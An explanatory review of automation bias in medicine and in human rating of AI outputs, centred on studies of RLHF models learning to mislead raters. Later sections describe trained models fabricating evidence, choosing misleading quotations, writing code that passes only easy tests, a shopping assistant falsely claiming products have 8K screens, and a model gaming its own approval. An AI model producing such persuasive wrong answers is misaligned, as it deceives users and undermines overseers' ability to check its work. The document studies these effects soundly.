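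The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' top-choice diagnosis.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course evidently didn't make them immune to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. AI-Rx concludes that the problem isn't one of education, which goes further than this evidence allows.

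Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any benefit from correct advice. Physicians working alone might have scored between the two groups.

This could reconcile the trial with a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Laypeople were much easier to sway. Explanations from a language model improved their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

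Medical students also seem vulnerable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

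*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the unaided baseline. That drop is over-reliance in the strict sense. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

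### What makes doctors more or less susceptible

Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017) systematically reviewed earlier evidence from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that in the studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed, clinicians abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a meta-analysis in which erroneous advice made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, a clinician who is wrong 20% of the time unaided would be wrong about 25% of the time with bad advice.

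Goddard and colleagues list inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload, trust in the system and interface design as factors that may make automation bias stronger or weaker. Later research has not settled whether they do so consistently. Automation bias can also occur when people do only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks such as detecting cancer on scans and interpreting electrocardiograms.

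*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. Consistent with this, Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software did the most harm on the cancers that were hardest to detect.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. The pathologists in its own study relied slightly more on it.

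Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. The second result may not mean that confidence causes reliance, because agreeing with the AI could make people feel more confident.

Experience is the best-supported predictor of how much doctors rely on the software. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when software disagreed with them. Dratsch and colleagues' results also suggest that less experienced doctors are more easily swayed.

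All of this evidence concerns advice that doctors could see and reject. Skill may offer less protection when the software fails to flag a problem. The most skilled mammogram readers had the largest drop in performance on hard cancers, few of which the software had marked correctly, and the more experienced pilots in the 1998 simulator study made more omission errors. Two findings from different settings can't establish a pattern, but they match Skitka's result that training reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged.

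## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Looking up the claims in a chatbot's answer takes time, but people can judge its tone almost immediately and may take confidence as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

### The same models, sounding sure or unsure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss factual errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. For some answers, they added an instruction about style. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, and two more asked for simple or complex language. The raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

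One model was asked how to make sloe gin. When instructed to be assertive, it gave a recipe straight away. When instructed to be hesitant, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

Three groups of crowdworkers judged 1,500 answers. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The second marked whether each answer contained particular errors, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. The third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. Nobody could join more than one group, so a rater's opinion of quality couldn't influence the assertiveness ratings.

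The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made. Hosking and colleagues themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers with no instruction to 24% with the hesitant one.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the authors |
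|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers undercounted factual errors in every version, by about 5 percentage points for hesitant answers and 22 for assertive ones. They found errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in hesitant ones, whereas the authors found them about twice as often. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

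The gap would have widened somewhat even if tone had no effect on raters, because the assertive answers contained more errors. A rater who always misses four errors in five would miss more in those answers but would also catch more, whereas the crowdworkers marked fewer.

Raters showed the same pattern with answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed a fact in the article. They marked 2.6% of assertive answers as having this problem, while the authors marked 19.3%. For hesitant answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

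The raters probably undercounted errors partly because they spent too little time checking. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that the median rater spent less than three minutes reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error.

### How far to trust these results

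The authors' annotations are the weakest part of the experiment. The authors knew the hypothesis, and an answer's tone could have influenced them too. They may also have counted small inaccuracies that crowdworkers thought too minor to mark. A stricter standard could explain much of the gap between the two groups on ordinary answers, but it doesn't easily explain why crowdworkers marked fewer errors when the tone became more assertive.

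The samples were also small. The authors' percentages fit 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive version and 6 out of 48 in the hesitant one, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' percentages come from several times as many answers, so the fall from 7.1% to 2.2% is more reliable.

These rates also don't show how many of the crowdworkers' marks were right. Some of the hesitant answers they marked as wrong may have been correct. In signal detection terms, tone may have shifted the raters' criterion (how readily they marked an answer wrong) without changing their sensitivity (how well they told wrong answers from correct ones). If so, making every answer sound hesitant would lead raters to reject more wrong answers and more correct ones.

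It is also unclear whether raters miss errors in confident answers because of automation bias or because of a more general tendency to trust confident wording. Hosking and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by style, and find non-native speakers less credible. Their raters knew the answers came from a chatbot, but no group rated the same answers believing that a person had written them, so a confident human might have misled the raters just as easily.

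### What overall scores reward

Developers often collect only an overall score or preference, so it matters how much that score depends on tone. In the experiment, quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings and 0.53 with complexity ratings.

A correlation doesn't show that raters gave higher scores *because* an answer was assertive. Good answers may also come across as more assertive. This is more likely because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is often persuasive on its merits.

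The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than those written without an instruction, and hesitant answers scored lowest. However, the instructions changed more than tone. For example, a rater who wanted a recipe for sloe gin but got one for ordinary gin had good reason to give it a low score.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. They fitted a regression that predicted the score from the errors a separate group of raters had marked. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

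This may understate how much raters care about factual errors. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and the later experiment suggests that they missed most factual errors. If the people giving overall scores also missed these errors, their scores couldn't reflect them. For training, it makes little difference whether raters overlook an error or forgive it, because the model gets a high score either way.

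A rater's overall impression can also affect what they mark as false. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The confident tone in the main experiment could similarly have created a good impression that made errors seem less likely.

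Asking raters about errors first may help. Some raters went through a list of errors before giving an overall score, and their scores matched the marked errors more closely than the scores of raters who had no list. That may be partly because people like to be consistent with what they have just written. Asking about errors first also wouldn't help with errors that raters don't notice.

### Programmers and imitation models in 2023

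Two other studies from the same year found that people liked well-written answers that were wrong, though neither isolated the effect of style.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and 52% of them contained incorrect information. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers were more formal than human ones and used about 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps".

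Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without telling them which was which. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run the code or search for documentation. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. Asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions.

The programmers still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's). When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions, so a random choice among them would have been wrong about 63% of the time. With only 12 participants, the difference between 77% and 63% may mean little.

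In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers to test whether this was a cheap way to match ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

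But the imitation models hadn't gained ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. By GPT-4's assessment, the share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

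The raters were rewarding more than style, because the imitation models had become much better at following instructions. The factual test also used different questions from those the crowdworkers saw, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. The study most clearly shows that a model can come close to a better one in human ratings even when it has far less factual knowledge.

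### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Later experiments separated individual features of style more clearly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) varied explanation length and expressed confidence separately. Participants read a model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For one of the three models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

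People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was how often a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would score 0.5. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that raters preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive.

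Expressions of confidence strongly affected participants' trust, which was highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure", and lowest for "I am not sure". In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 96% of answers beginning "I am certain it's" but 4% of those beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

When an AI expresses doubt, people may check its answer or discard it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Three groups also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The answers were otherwise identical across the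 three groups.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

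The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general, since the group that saw first-person hedges was about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%).

This benefit depended on the AI's low accuracy. The AI was right only half the time, while people working without it got 74% of the questions right, so they gained by relying on it less. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could lead people to reject correct answers. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

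A more recent experiment found no such gain from showing a model's uncertainty as scores or highlights. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the argument, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A comparison group saw none of these.

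Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences, and the displays didn't change people's confidence in the AI's answers. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% in the comparison group). Perhaps they took the unhighlighted words as safe, much as mammogram readers seem to have taken a missing mark as reassuring. Scores for each step led people to search the web less often, on 25% of questions instead of 34%.

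These results don't contradict the earlier findings about wording, because the answers were the same for every group. They suggest that adding a confidence score won't necessarily offset a persuasive answer. The scores may have been too unreliable to help, since models often assign high confidence to wrong answers and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for good scores.

### When confidence is a fair cue

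Trusting confident wording can be reasonable when a rater can't check an answer, since people who know a subject often speak about it with more confidence. For model outputs, this depends on how well the confidence of the model's wording matches its accuracy.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A rater who can't check the answers approves those that sound confident and rejects those that sound hesitant.

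| How the model uses confident wording | Confident answers | Hesitant answers | Rater's verdicts that are right | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when it is right | 60, of which 54 correct | 40, of which 16 correct | 78% | 20% |
| At random | 60, of which 42 correct | 40, of which 28 correct | 54% | 60% |
| Always | 100, of which 70 correct | None | 70% | 100% |

Approving everything would give 70% correct verdicts. A rater who relies on confident wording does better than that with the model in the top row, but worse with a model that sounds confident at random. If the model always sounds confident, the rater approves every wrong answer.

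Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference:

odds that a confident answer is correct = odds that any answer is correct × P(confident if correct) / P(confident if wrong)

For all three models, the odds that an answer is correct are 70 to 30, or about 2.3, before considering its wording. The model in the top row sounds confident in 54 of its 70 correct answers (77%) and 6 of its 30 wrong ones (20%), a ratio of about 3.9. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 9 to 1, so a confident answer from this model has a 90% chance of being correct. For the other two models, the ratio is 1, so confident wording should not change the rater's opinion.

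Real models seem to fall between these cases. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations about political claims sounded with the probability the model assigned to its own verdict. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations often sounded assertive when that probability was low.

Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. They judged answers more accurately in cases where the stated confidence matched the internal probability, so trusting confident wording was reasonable in those cases.

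However, better judgments about the model didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants recognised more of the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones. This lack of knowledge matters less for a rater, who may only need to reject a wrong answer.

If a model sounds confident mostly when it is right, someone using a chatbot can save time by trusting its confident answers. But a rater has a reason not to rely on wording even then, because developers need raters to give them information that the model's wording doesn't. If raters approve whatever sounds confident, training on their ratings could teach the model to sound confident all the time. The model would then move from the top row of the table to the bottom, because its wording would no longer indicate whether it was right.

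## Does RLHF teach models to convince raters?

If raters approve answers that merely sound right, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this by training models with RLHF and asking people to check the models' work from before and after. They used the term "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", for a model getting better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right when its developers didn't intend to teach it that.

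Earlier researchers had built misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive people or by training it to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces models that mislead people. They described their own training as ordinary, but a later re-examination of their code disputes that.

### Two tasks and three rewards

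In the paper, R* is an output's true correctness, R-human is the verdict of a person with limited time, and R-train is the automatic score used in training. U-sophistry occurs when raising R-train also raises R-human but leaves R* roughly unchanged.

For the reading task, a model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Each question came with two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

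For the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a benchmark of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests APPS supplies for the problem, an average of 34.

The researchers started from two open models with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. They taught each one to imitate good sample answers and then applied RLHF in three setups:

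| Setup | Model | What training rewarded | Raters | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | Llama 2 | A high score from a reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts about answers and arguments | 35 | 3 minutes |
| Reading, general reward | Llama 2 | A high score from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots | 35 | 3 minutes |
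| Programming | DeepSeek-Coder | Passing the two easiest tests | 10 | 10 minutes |

The programming reward contained no human ratings, because the researchers had too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers used two simple tests as a substitute. The substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, which was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

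### Paid and selected raters

The raters for the reading task were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The raters for the programming task were university students experienced in Python, who could run the code and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round. Those dropped included readers who blindly agreed with the model's arguments, so the main experiment excluded the clearest cases of automation bias.

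Raters had a financial reason to be right, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per verdict, a rater would earn $60 an hour if always right and $30 if always wrong.

Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. For programmers, pay depended on confidence as well as accuracy. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at partial confidence, a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $2 by admitting it but $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities. The verdicts are less of a concern, because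 programmers still earned the most on average by choosing the verdict they thought likelier.

### More approval without more accuracy

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but raters approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

| Setup | False positive rate, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
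| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives two of these as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which a reader could mistake for relative increases. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setup. This makes the comparison fairer, because the trained model might otherwise have failed on a different, trickier set of questions. Questions in the reading task had only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and the raters' verdicts differed because of the arguments.

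The raters might simply have become more lenient, approving more correct and incorrect outputs alike. The other two columns help to rule this out. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving one more correct output raises approval and lowers error. If the model's accuracy stays the same, then:

change in the share of correct outputs approved = (change in approval − change in error rate) / (2 × accuracy)

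About half of the reading answers were correct, so the share of correct answers that raters approved rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward. The change was close to zero for programming. Raters therefore approved many more wrong outputs and hardly any more correct ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell, which a shift in their criterion alone would not explain.

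The error rate rose for most raters in all three setups (71% in the first, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so a few gullible raters can't account for the result either. The third setup had only 10 programmers, and its result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the others).

The raters also did not try less hard after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, so any extra effort would not have shown in their times.

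The raters had three minutes, but most people would need about fifteen to read 3,700 words. Even before RLHF, the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

### How wrong outputs became harder to reject

Raters' explanations of their verdicts gave the researchers some idea of what had changed. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters noticed. After RLHF, it looked more authoritative. On a question about open-access journals, for example, the RLHF-trained model backed its wrong answer with figures on how much open access would add to national economies, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

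The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is hard to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, a clear sign to the rater that something was wrong. After training, the arguments still contained reasoning errors, but they were subtler.

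In the programming task, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, a rater recognized that the initial model's program was wrong but missed the errors in the trained model's program, even though the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%.

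Raters also looked for typical mistakes, such as code that fails at the start of a list. One exercise asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Raters easily spotted that the initial model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five of the rater's tests.

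The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on testing and less on understanding the code.

It is debatable whether the programming result counts as persuasion. The training process rewarded the model when its programs passed two easy tests, and raters also checked programs mainly by running a handful of easy tests. A model could therefore fool these raters by learning to pass easy tests, without learning anything about people. In that case, the result would be stronger evidence of weak checking than of persuasion.

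Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity. They adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, from earlier work on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The probe had scored 99.3% on that model, where guessing would score 50%, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Perhaps the RLHF-trained model had no internal signal marking its wrong programs as wrong, since nobody had trained it to write bad code on cue.

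### Training on correct answers instead

To test whether the flawed reward was the cause, the researchers repeated the training with R* as the reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for writing code that passed every test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. Programmers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

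This supports the idea that the reward matters, rather than RLHF's learning algorithm as such. The reading half of the comparison is harder to interpret. Training on R* didn't reward the model for improving its arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as a rejection, weak arguments kept the false positive rate low even when raters hadn't found the error.

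### Missing stories and cut-off prompts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the paper but came to question it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that they first reproduced the main training result for reading with the general reward, in which the reward went up and accuracy went slightly down. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before RLHF answered B on 88.5% of questions.

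Chandna and colleagues traced this to how much of each story the models received. The code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These figures rely on one AI model's judgment and on a strict standard, which required the text to settle the answer unambiguously. However, GPT-4o chose the correct answer over 90% of the time when it had the full story, so it could interpret the stories.

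The reward models had even less information. During RLHF, both scored the argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples that left the story out. Without the story, a reward model can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that sound like the ones people accepted.

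Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these limits. One of its appendices does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model was given part of it. Readers could not have worked out from this which models had access to the evidence.

In these conditions, the reading model could learn almost nothing except how to persuade, because it couldn't find the correct answer to most questions and wouldn't have been reliably rewarded for finding it.

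The programming setup had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off prompts at 384 tokens, which removed part of the exercise in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. That would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to confuse raters. Chandna and his co-authors would still be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result.

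### Training with the full story

The re-examiners then repeated the reading task with the general reward, one of the three setups, with several changes. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can take in much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

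Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (An appendix to the re-examination describes a rise from 36% to 70% over the training run, without explaining the different starting point.)

Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they ran another test with the new model and instructions but with stories still missing or shortened as before. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the story. They also report that reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, had already disappeared in this test.

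That last conclusion depends on the definition of reward hacking. The re-examination's definition requires the reward to rise and accuracy to fall. Here the reward rose and accuracy hardly changed, which one would also expect if the model were learning to argue better for guesses. U-sophistry doesn't require accuracy to fall. Nobody tested whether the arguments had become more convincing, which would have required human raters.

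The re-examination also did not retrain the models for the task-specific reading setup or the programming setup, and it did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, more than the team's academic budget could easily cover.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described their work as a "model organism", a model built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not instructed the models to deceive people, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and they argued that a reward with exploitable flaws doesn't make the result intentional.

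They also defended the setup as realistic. Popular reinforcement learning software often truncates long inputs, and although the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, many others can't. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

The point about raters has some merit. The human readers had the story and still did only slightly better than guessing, so a reward model without the story was not very different from the people it stood for. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier research behind this design gave judges other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Without such help, nothing connects the reward to the story.

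The defence of the shortened stories is weaker. Limited time explains why a rater might not read the whole passage, but it doesn't justify withholding the full passage from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who wanted correct answers would fix this. The label "model organism" also fits the work poorly, because the paper describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with experiments that deliberately produce misleading models.

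For predicting what other developers' models will do, whether the training was representative of how those developers train matters more than whether anyone intended the models to mislead. Training can be unrepresentative even if nobody intended it to produce misleading models.

### A claim about raters and a claim about training

The experiment supports two claims that readers often treat as one: that persuasive wrong answers fooled paid, motivated raters, and that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

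The claim about raters still holds after the re-examination. People looked at real outputs, and the gold labels came from careful readers and full sets of tests. Whether a wrong argument misled its reader does not depend on how the argument was produced. The result also fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

This result applies to raters who couldn't check everything. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' expertise, so more time might have helped a lot. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as bias, and three minutes for a text that takes fifteen minutes to read is close to such a workload. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

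The claim that RLHF teaches models to convince raters is much weaker for the reading task, where the setup left the model little to learn except persuasion. For programming, the claim is uncertain. Truncation was less severe, but nobody has repeated the training without it, and developers would not usually base the reward on two easy tests.

The re-examination accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and says that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. It doubts that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgments. It doesn't establish that RLHF is harmless once the models see the full story.

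A model can also become more misleading while becoming more accurate. Suppose raters in the repaired setup had approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original, 46.7% before RLHF and 70.2% after. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. The model would be safer to rely on overall, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. The re-examination measured only accuracy, not how raters responded, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

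### Similar experiments with simulated raters

Later experiments have looked for the same pattern in other setups, with AI systems supplying the feedback. These experiments can test whether training a model on a fallible judge's feedback makes its wrong answers more convincing to that judge, but not how people would respond.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants based on small Llama models. A larger language model played the customer, decided what, if anything, to buy, and compared the service it received in two conversations. The assistant could see each product's features but the customer could not, so the assistant always had the information it needed to answer truthfully. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product earned a positive score, which was higher the closer the price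 was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the trained assistant said that two products had 8K screens, though neither did. When customers gave feedback only after learning how their purchases had turned out, satisfaction and real value both rose.

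This answers part of the criticism of the reading experiment, since the model could see the facts during training. The customer, however, could not see them, much like the reward models that never saw the story, whereas real shoppers can often look up a screen's resolution.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94% and its false positive rate as a judge rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The same model got 93% of the problems right when asked to solve them with room to reason.

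The mistakes also became more convincing to judge models not used in the training. A Llama judge's false positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. U-sophistry can affect people only if the mistakes carry over to them in a similar way, because RLHF optimises an automatic score and the human raters see the results only afterwards.

As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a control suggested that the reward was the cause. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval did not become inflated.

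Accuracy was so low because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. This was deliberate, to see how the effect depends on how often the model can be right. The gap between approval and accuracy follows from simple arithmetic:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. For a model that is right 21% of the time, the gap can be at most 79 points, and the observed gap was 74. When the model could reason first, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9.

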